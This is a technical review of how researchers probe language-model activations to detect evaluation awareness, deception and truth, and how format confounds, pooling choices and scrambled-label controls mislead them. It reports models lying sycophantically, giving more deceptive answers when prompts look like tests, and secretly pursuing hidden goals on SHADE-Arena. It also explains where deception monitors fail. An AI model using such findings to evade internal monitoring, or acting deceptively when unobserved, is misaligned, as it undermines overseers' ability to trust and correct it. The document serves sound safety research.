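The first probe sorted the prompts by format at every layer reported. Further rewrites showed that layout mattered much more than tone. When DeepSeek-V3 put user messages into formal academic prose but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none as tests. When the rewrites also had a benchmark layout, the probe classified 88% to 91% as tests.

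Devbunova also found that DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly filled in answers in some multiple-choice rewrites. The probe classified 55% to 70% of these rewrites as tests before the cleanup and 94% to 95% afterwards. The stray answers had made the effect of format look smaller than it was.

The two-dimensional example shows why training on all four groups helps. With equal numbers in each group, the positive texts centre on (2,0) and (2,3), which average to (2,1.5). The negative texts centre on (0,0) and (0,3), which average to (0,1.5). The difference of means is (2,0), so the format component cancels out and only the state component remains.

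However, the second probe's success doesn't show that it detects evaluation. Its test prompts all came from benchmarks and MuTual, its user prompts all came from ShareGPT, and the held-out texts came from the same sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. Within the benchmark format, it could also have learned to recognise DeepSeek-V3's writing, since that model wrote all the user requests and none of the test questions. Given 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, the probe classified none of them as tests. A probe that recognised tests in any format might be expected to catch some of them, unless the model takes harmful requests to be real.

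### Format as evidence of a test

A model that receives a question with four lettered options could reasonably conclude, as a person might, that it is a test. The first probe's 94.5% would then correctly reflect the model's state, even though the request came from a user. Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, which the model can't see. A single opening line from MuTual contains little to suggest a benchmark, so even a model that is good at recognising tests might not recognise this one.

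The experiment therefore shows that the probe's output follows the format, but it doesn't show whether the model's own assessment does too. There is some evidence that it does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave the same four groups of prompts to 32 models and scored the models' own judgements of whether each prompt was a test. The best model had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, because it too judged by format. The first probe may therefore have been reading a real but mistaken belief.

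Changing a prompt's form can also change how models behave. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to sound more like real use. The share of prompts that a probe from Nguyen and colleagues scored above the threshold for real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4% after rewriting, compared with 15.1% after randomly altering sentences. With the rewritten prompts, the share of deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percentage points across six models.

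These results are hard to attribute to form alone. Xiong and colleagues generated seven rewrites of each prompt and kept the one with the highest probe score, but the random alterations did not go through this selection. The rewriting could also change the task. In their published example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the rewrite, a user asks for advice on spreading such rumours.

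### How well do word counts separate the texts?

Noël checked how easily surface features separate test prompts from real requests in the 400 texts that both Manek and Chaudhary et al. used for their findings about model size. A classifier that used only the counts of 725 words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on texts it hadn't been trained on. With shuffled labels it reached 0.515, and text length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to test prompts, while "write", "message" and "me" pointed to real requests. Any direction that correlates with the format or source of these texts can therefore separate the two groups.

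This doesn't mean counting words works better than reading activations, because the word classifier learned from labelled examples of the same 400 texts, whereas the directions came from a separate contrast set. A fairer comparison would train the word classifier on the contrast set too, then apply it to the 400 texts.

The result weakens one of Nayan and colleagues' conclusions. They trained probes on some of these 400 texts and tested them on rewritten versions of the others. The rewrites reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probes' AUROCs stayed at or above 0.98. They concluded that the model's internal distinction between testing and real use doesn't depend on format. But if the rewrites kept enough of the original vocabulary or subject matter, a probe could score that well without detecting awareness. Running a word classifier on the rewrites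 would show how much of the difference remained in their wording.

### Control tasks and control directions

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model couldn't have represented these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word.

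They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's accuracy on the real task is no evidence of a better representation, because it could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well. The control also affected the choice of layer, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

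*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but criticises control tasks. In a control task, "love" always has the same tag, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so the control task differs from the real task in more than the meaning of the labels.

A difference-of-means direction has no chance to memorise the scoring texts, because it comes from a separate contrast set. Noël therefore scrambled the labels in the contrast set instead. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two texts in pair i, the control direction is

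d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. Setting every sᵢ to +1 gives the real direction. The model, texts, pooling and scoring rule stay the same. Repeating this 200 times shows what score the procedure produces when the labels mean nothing.

Noël applied this control to Manek's scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which had produced the published results, so Noël tried both. Across the four models and two formats, the control directions' average score was between 70% and 116% of the published score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the control averages were 0.220 and 0.203.

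The prompt format also determined which models seemed to show awareness. One model beat its control average by at least two standard deviations with only the first format, and two others did so with only the second. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, and the control average was 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other.

### Why meaningless directions can score well

A direction chosen at random will separate two groups of texts if the groups differ in many ways at once. Let δ be the difference between the group means, Σ the covariance matrix within the groups and D the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length one, the squared gap between the means is on average |δ|²/D, and the variance is on average tr(Σ)/D, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. The D cancels in the ratio, which gives

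d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ) and AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

Here d′ is the gap between the means in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d′ is 0.25, the AUROC is 0.57.

If the groups differed along only one direction, the ratio would be about 1/D, and a random direction would rarely do much better than chance. Noël measured ratios 100 to 1,000 times larger. The formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. Choosing the best layer raises the score further.

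By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. The texts were different, but the averaging may also matter. A random direction is as likely to rank the groups backwards as forwards, so AUROCs of 0.4 and 0.6 average to 0.5. Noël instead scores each by its distance from chance, which is 0.1 in both cases, and then takes the best layer. Researchers can therefore compare a control direction with the real one only if they score both the same way.

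Flipping the signs doesn't always remove the meaning either. If every pair has the same difference v, then d(s) is v multiplied by the average of the signs. Unless the signs cancel exactly, d(s) lies along the same line as the real direction and separates the texts equally well. The pairs in Manek's contrast set vary enough to avoid this problem. Noël's framings give almost the same direction whatever the task text, so they would need a different control.

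### A failed control doesn't show that the state is absent

A real direction may score no better than a scrambled one because the scoring texts are too easy to separate. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, the application inputs are set B, where every text with the state is multiple-choice and every text without it is plain. Direction A, which tracks only the state, and a direction that tracks only the format both have an AUROC of 1, so the tie doesn't show whether the model represents the state.

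Noël found a similar problem with refusal, the state of being about to decline a request. Word counts scored 0.993 at separating harmful from harmless instructions, the same as for awareness of being tested. Over 11 combinations of model and state, only three real directions beat their control average by two standard deviations. But the refusal directions had little room to beat their controls, because their AUROCs were already close to 1.

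The results for Qwen2.5-7B are also less conclusive than they first appear. Its scores were similar across many layers, so the choice of best layer was unstable, and Noël's attempt to rebuild the released direction gave a different score. This measurement may contain too little signal to confirm or rule out awareness. Noël and Devbunova both leave open whether models represent being tested.

### Choices that published methods leave out

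Activations depend on the procedure used to collect them as well as on the texts. Noël tried to reproduce published scores, but the published description didn't specify which layers to search, whether to drop certain tokens, whether to shorten long prompts or how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the description. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source and roughly ten times as much as the choice of model.

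These choices also affected reliability. The generalizability coefficient was 0.526 with the version held fixed, but fell to 0.041 when the result also had to hold across versions. The exact share depends on how different Noël made the 12 versions, and Noël again used few models. Still, some choices that look too minor to mention in a paper changed results. In one case, a file had been saved with Windows line endings, which changed the tokens and reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

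Special tokens cause a similar problem. Many models, including smaller ones in the OLMo-2 family, add a marker at the start of every text, but OLMo-2-32B doesn't. An average over all tokens would include this marker for some sizes and not others, so Noël removed it throughout. Chat templates add more markers around the user's message, so the "last token" may be a template marker rather than the end of the message. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template markers differs between models, which can change the best position for collecting activations. Truncation can also change the last token by cutting off the end of a long prompt.

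Noël first recommended excluding the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, but withdrew the recommendation after testing it on framings that hadn't informed it. The estimated change in the coefficient ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so excluding these layers could help or harm.

Rounding can make a working probe appear to fail. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) corrects an earlier result in which a probe on averaged activations had scored near chance. The probe chose between classes by comparing numbers in the thousands that differed by about 1. The calculation used a 16-bit format that can represent only every eighth or sixteenth whole number in that range, so rounding erased the difference. The probe worked when the calculation used 32 bits.

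Researchers can collect activations while the model writes its own answer or while it processes an answer supplied to it. With supplied text, the model may register that a statement is false without intending to deceive. If the model wrote all the honest answers and someone else wrote all the deceptive ones, a probe could also learn to detect authorship. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) guarded against this when they assembled 163,016 transcripts for training deception probes. Where they used answers that models had generated themselves, they added supplied answers of the same kind. They also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and number of messages.

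### Pooling can reverse the effect of format

The choice of pooling rule may make little difference on average. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 features of text, such as academic tone and hedging, in three models. The best rule had a mean AUROC of 0.7799, compared with 0.7640 for the last token. But the average includes features that every rule detected easily and others that none detected well. On the six features of intermediate difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The method used to construct the direction mattered more than the pooling rule, and two common methods differed by 0.15.

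No rule for selecting or pooling tokens is best for every purpose. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested readouts of environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum over all tokens worked best for social and governance content.

Problems can also arise when researchers build a direction from one set of tokens and score texts on another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) built directions from last tokens, then scored each text by its highest score over all tokens. This did worse than scoring the last token in every comparison the paper reported. The paper didn't build directions from all tokens, so the result shows a mismatch between the two steps rather than a general weakness of taking the maximum. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the middle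 layers of Nemotron3-49B gave an AUROC near 0.5 (chance) at the last token, but averaging the scores over all tokens lowered it to about 0.3, which means the ranking was reversed.

A September 2026 experiment tested whether the pooling rule changes the effect of format. It used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The experimenter trained deception probes on 287 role-playing dialogues and applied them to 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong. Each answer appeared both as the original response, with its reasoning, and as a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. One probe used activations averaged over the whole response, and another used activations averaged over its last four tokens.

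| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same change of format improved the ranking under one rule and worsened it under the other. The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter had chosen the four-token window on a different Llama model and settled on the analysis before this test, so the window wasn't picked to suit these results. Correcting an error in how the code assembled some training dialogues changed the difference to 0.395.

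The reason for the reversal is less clear. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so the comparison changes both the probe and the tokens. The fixed sentence also keeps the selected answer but removes the reasoning that was used to label responses deceptive, so the test measures how well the probes recover a label without its original evidence. Neither probe was useful with the fixed sentence, since both AUROCs were below 0.5.

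The responses also came from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the smaller model was processing text it had not written. The questions are another possible clue to the label, since the source benchmark alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.946. The reversal also appeared within each benchmark, but one had only 21 deceptive answers and the other only 29 honest ones. The experiment tested one fixed sentence and confirmed the effect on one model. In an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B, the sentence had almost no effect under whole-response pooling.

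### Controls that separate state from form

Researchers can use matched rewrites to deal with the problem while collecting activations. Agarwal used them for seven of the 17 features. For hedging, for instance, Agarwal made negative examples with a set of rules that removed or replaced the hedging words in a passage and left the rest unchanged. The two versions differed in length by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten features, the negative passages came from different sources.

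All six features on which every pooling rule scored above 0.90 were in the second group. Five of the seven features with matched rewrites scored near chance. Differences between sources may explain some of this gap, but the features also differ, since hedging depends on a few words and academic tone runs through a whole passage. Building both types of contrast set for the same feature would show how much the sources contribute. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite both sides, or its style could become a new confound.

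A text-only baseline measures how well the label can be predicted without activations. It should be trained on the same texts as the readout and applied to the same inputs. Word counts are a useful minimum, but a language model can use clues in the text that word counts leave out. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent may secretly pursue a second goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. A monitor without access to the model's internal state could therefore achieve most of the probe's performance on this set.

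A scrambled-label control tests whether the score is higher than the same procedure would produce with meaningless labels. It can't reveal a format confound in the contrast set. If every positive text is multiple-choice and no negative text is, the real labels separate the formats consistently and the scrambled labels don't, so a readout that detects only format can easily beat the control.

Swapping the formats reveals a detector that tracks format instead of the state. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the texts with the state are now plain and those without it are multiple-choice. Along direction A, the texts with the state score 2.00 and those without it score 0, so the AUROC stays at 1. Along direction B, they score 1.11 and 2.50, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. However, if the model treats the format as evidence of the state, even an accurate readout will change with the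 format. The researcher then needs texts that explicitly describe a context that contradicts what the format suggests.

The strictest of these controls uses the same text in both conditions. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models to have different hidden goals, then had both deny having the first model's goal, so the denial was a lie from the first model and true from the second. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe trained on other falsehoods still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The wording of the denial can't explain this result, although some other effect of the models' training might. Having both models deny the second model's goal would test that, because a probe that detects only a fixed difference between the models would still rank the first as more deceptive, even though the second would now be lying.

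## Does a readout built on one set of inputs work on another?

Matched rewrites and swapped formats remove only the confounds a researcher has thought of. A broader check is to apply the readout to texts that differ from the collection inputs in many ways at once. If a direction found with statements about cities also separates true sums from false ones, it can't depend on anything specific to cities. Researchers have run many of these transfer tests on truth probes, and the results range from ranking true statements above false ones almost perfectly to reversing that order almost completely.

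### How to read a train-by-test matrix

Studies of transfer usually report a grid with one row for each training dataset and one column for each test dataset. The diagonal shows results for native probes, which are trained and tested on different texts from the same dataset.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for truth and the second for whether the text follows an instruction. Set 1 contains no instructions, so true statements centre on (2,0) and false ones on (0,0). In set 2, the prompt asks for accuracy, so true statements also follow the instruction and centre on (2,3), while false ones centre on (0,0). In set 3, the prompt asks for wrong answers, so true statements centre on (2,0) and false ones on (0,3). If both numbers have a variance of 1 within each class, the difference-of-means directions give these AUROCs.

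| Direction built from | Tested on set 1 | Tested on set 2 | Tested on set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Set 2 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Set 3 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Sets 2 and 3 together | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Datasets differ in difficulty, so it makes sense to compare each cell with the native probe in the same column. An AUROC of 0.70 is poor if the native probe gets 0.99 but good if it gets 0.72. The grid can also be asymmetric. Set 1's direction gets 0.92 on set 2, but set 2's direction gets only 0.78 on set 1.

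A value well below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the direction tracks something negatively correlated with the label. Set 2's direction gets 0.16 on set 3 because it partly tracks instruction-following, which is associated with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. Reversing the direction would raise the value on set 3 to 0.84 but lower the value on set 2 from 0.99 to 0.01.

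On sets 2 and 3, the native probes score higher than a probe could by tracking truth alone, because they also use instruction-following. A probe that tracked only truth would therefore seem to lose some performance in transfer, even though it would be the better measure of truth.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a large matrix of this kind for Llama-2-13b-chat. It covers 18 datasets, eight ways of fitting a probe and ten layers, which gives about 1,500 probes. Each probe is scored by recovered accuracy, which is its accuracy as a percentage of the best native probe's. Among probes from the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% on average, and the best probe recovered 92.8%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because guessing between two options can also score highly on this measure. If the best native probe is right 62.5% of the time, a coin toss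 recovers 80%. The author had not published the native accuracies, but told a reader who asked about this that they had looked sensible.

### Why truth probes failed on the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained some of the first truth probes in 2023. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that these probes failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that they had picked up something other than truth, possibly how probable the text was. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B and found that it was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model rates "France" as the most probable country, although that completion makes the statement false.

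Negated statements can show whether a probe tracks truth or probability. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on translations of Spanish words, where truth and probability correlated at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the two were opposed. Probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") did much better. They were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, although the two datasets have little in common besides the distinction between true and false statements.

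In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that truth occupies two directions instead of one. Along the general direction, t_G, true statements score higher whether or not they are negated. Along the polarity direction, t_P, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

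τ t_G + τ p t_P.

The difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between these two differences is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

A probe trained on affirmative statements should therefore work on negated ones if the general part is larger than the polarity part. If the polarity part is larger, the probe's predictions on negated statements should be reversed. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity part, t_P, just as training on all four groups cancelled the effect of format in Devbunova's experiment.

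The relative strength of the general and polarity directions depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.10, so the formula gives a cosine of −0.58. Consistent with this, probes trained on plain city statements at layers 4 to 10 reversed on the negated versions, with AUROCs close to 0. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two directions explained about 0.33 each. From the middle layers on, the general direction dominated and the probes transferred well.

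The two-dimensional picture may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing, as the paper argues, rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth. The in-domain score does not reveal this, because the probes were already near perfect on plain city statements at layer 4.

### Added questions and harder statements

The wording around a statement can also change the truth direction. As described earlier, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found a low cosine between truth directions found with and without an instruction. The cosine was lowest for simple facts, where the two directions were almost perpendicular. One of the prompts put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions were closely aligned with those from the bare statements, so the question alone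 did not cause the change. Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it also lowered the cosine, though less than a request to judge correctness did.

One possible explanation is that the probe reads the vector at the last token. At the end of a bare statement, that vector may summarise the statement. After "Answer:", the model is about to reply, so the vector may represent the coming yes or no. Both representations would separate true from false statements, but they could lie along different directions.

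Other transfer failures came from the difficulty of the statements. One dataset contained statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"), and another contained the same kind of statement about five. A probe trained on the two-city statements got an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones, while one trained on the five-city statements got 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained usable information about the five-city statements, but the two-city probe missed most of it.

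The two datasets may require different processing. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in France without counting. The native probe's score fell as soon as the list grew to three cities and fell little further at four or five, which fits this explanation. But longer lists also make longer statements, and the paper doesn't rule out an effect of length. Even the native probe scored only 0.82, which suggests that part of the problem lies in how the model represents the harder statements and not in the choice of training texts.

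### Failed transfer doesn't show that nothing is shared

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that such failures don't show that the model has several separate notions of truth. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or as ethical judgement. A probe trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others.

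Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its original answer and adopted the expert's. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they counted true statements as the lies because they went against what the user had asked for. Probes trained on the five truth types scored only about 0.55 on these two datasets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the truth types.

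The 0.28 is low partly because of how the expectation-inverted labels define a lie. They mark false statements as honest, so a probe that learned anything about factual truth from them would rank ordinary statements backwards.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on every one. A shared direction can therefore exist even when no single dataset is enough to find it. The bottom row of the example matrix shows how this can happen. The direction from set 2 or set 3 alone gives reversed results on the other set, but the two sets together give a direction that works on every set, because instruction-following cancels out and truth remains.

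A joint probe can work on two domains even if they share no feature. Suppose the classes separate only along the first axis in one domain and only along the second in the other, with a gap of 2 in each. Each domain's own direction scores 0.92 on that domain and 0.50 on the other. Training on both domains gives the diagonal direction (1,1), which scores 0.84 on each. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones.

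Testing the joint probe on a domain left out of its training would help distinguish a shared feature, which should carry over to the new domain, from a combination of separate features, which should not. The available evidence on sycophantic lying is discouraging, since probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored only 0.62 on it. They scored 0.74 in the base model, before it was trained to be a chat assistant. Finding a direction that covered sycophantic lying well seems to have required examples of it.

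A second experiment supports the idea that general and specific directions coexist. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations by projection, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this to get five mutually perpendicular directions, each with high accuracy across the domains. After removing these and some directions shared by only a few domains, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the rest. Many directions can therefore separate the same texts, and the training data determine which one a probe finds, so the phrase "the truth direction" is misleading.

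### Why ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer

The five perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0 with one another, yet all of them work on the same texts. Ying and colleagues propose a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Without Σ, this would be the ordinary cosine.

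The Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same texts. Probe A gives a text with activation x the score w_A·x. The numerator, w_Aᵀ Σ w_B, is the covariance between the two probes' scores over the test texts, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations.

Ordinary cosine compares the weights in every dimension, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the test activations have two uncorrelated dimensions, with a variance of 25 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Probe A has weights (1, 5) and probe B has (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (25 − 0.25)/(25 + 0.25) = 0.98, so they rank the texts almost identically, because the large weights in the second dimension barely affect the scores. Real activations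 have many dimensions like the second one. Llama-3.3-70B's vectors have 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions.

The Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets much better than the ordinary cosine did, with a linear fit giving an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.56. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.01 and 0.55 for the ordinary cosine.

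Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of this close fit to future work, but part of the fit follows from the definition. Their native probes separate the classes almost perfectly, so the native scores nearly match the labels. A transferred probe whose scores correlate with the native probe's scores must therefore correlate with the labels too. The fit would probably be looser for the five-city statements, where even the native probe gets only 0.82.

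The measure is also more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because computing it requires the native probe. Training that probe requires labelled texts from the test domain, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The measure is most useful for comparing directions from different collection inputs. For example, Noël's average cosine of 0.37 between framings does not show how similarly the directions rank the 400 scoring texts. A Mahalanobis cosine on those texts would show this.

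### Good transfer, with and without a common direction

Probes that detect machine-written text transfer well. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on Llama-3-8B's activations and averaged their scores over all layers. They used four benchmarks with four subsets each. The table compares native probes, which were trained on the same subset they are tested on, with probes trained on another subset of the same benchmark.

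| What differs between subsets | Native AUROC | Average transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Domain (scientific abstracts, Reddit, reviews, news) | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Language (English, German, Russian, Chinese) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Model that wrote the text | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Writing task | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 |

The probes' directions were closely aligned within each benchmark and moderately aligned across benchmarks. Quaremba and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared direction but say they haven't established a universal one. The table covers transfer only within benchmarks, whose subsets may share quirks from how the benchmark was built. Machine authorship is also an easier target than truth or deception in one respect, because it shows in the form of the text, so a probe that detects form is measuring roughly what it should.

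Probes trained on different datasets can work on each other's data even when their directions differ substantially. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes on a Twitter dataset and a Reddit dataset to separate rhetorical questions from requests for information. Probes trained on either dataset got AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. But the directions from the two datasets had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.4, and different questions scored as the most rhetorical depending on which dataset's direction was used.

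Yao and colleagues measured this disagreement by taking the top 20% of texts under each direction and dividing the number in both groups by the number in either. The result was often below 0.2, only a little better than the 0.11 or so expected from two random selections of 20%. Among the Reddit passages, the Reddit direction gave higher scores to questions that advanced a long argument, while the Twitter direction gave higher scores to short, punchy ones. The second-highest passage on the Twitter direction contained sincere requests for clarification.

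The choice of texts explains only part of this. Even within a single dataset, the top-ranked texts of a difference-of-means direction and a trained classifier overlapped by only about 0.25. The method of building the direction can therefore change which texts rank highest nearly as much as the dataset does. In both cases, an AUROC of 0.75 is compatible with two readouts that pick out quite different examples. This matters when using the highest-scoring texts to infer what the model represents.

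Testing a probe on new texts is most informative when they break a correlation that held in the training texts. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe on questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense. They then tested it on 80 questions in which the evidence contradicted common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, the probe identified the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, whereas a probe that had learned to detect common-sense plausibility would have favored the opposite answer. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time.

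### Matching deception probes to the kind of deception

Deception varies more than factual truth, since it includes bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues tested whether each kind needs its own probe. They took probes built from different pairs of instructions and applied them to ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies by Gemma 2 9B.

| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
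|---|---|
| Default instructions ("an honest person" or "a deceptive person") | 0.689 |
| Single best probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The last row is an upper bound on what matching could achieve with these probes, because picking the highest of 16 scores on each dataset inflates the mean. To see how much of the gain might be luck, they split each dataset in half and picked the probe that scored best on one half. The same probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

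Natarajan and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which they chose the probe before seeing any results. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception and tested the probe designed for that type. It beat the default probe on 12 of the datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with three expected by chance. Matching a probe to a description of the deception therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe. The prompts used to generate the new datasets told the model whether to practise the deception, which resembles how the probes were trained and may make the test easier.

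Even the matched probes did far worse than native ones, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that gap may come from quirks of each dataset that a native probe can use.

The largest gain was on a dataset in which the model has a reason to lie about facts it knows, where the default probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best matched probe 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out or play down information. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie. A probe that partly tracks whether the reply fits its instructions would likely score below 0.5 on this dataset.

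### Do lie detectors track compliance?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility directly. They had models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this first test, the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the question) differed between true and false answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the incorrect answer obeyed it, as when a model asked to use square brackets replies "(13)" instead of "[11]" to 7 + 6.

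The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four probes based on earlier work and one new probe. A high AUROC means the probe ranks correct answers as more truthful.

| Collection inputs | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
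| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe, with some prompts that demand wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All five probes do well in the first column. The first two fell below chance when the label could no longer be predicted from the prompt. Both had been built on inputs whose system prompt or instruction differed between the honest and dishonest cases. The next two still did well, and they had been built on inputs where the prompt didn't reveal the label. But all four reversed on the formatting test, which suggests that they partly track compliance.

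The new probe's training data mixed ordinary true and false statements with questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer, so truth and compliance were opposed in part of the data, much as in set 3 of the example matrix. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confound. Its score of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt is stronger evidence, because its training data included no personas with false beliefs.

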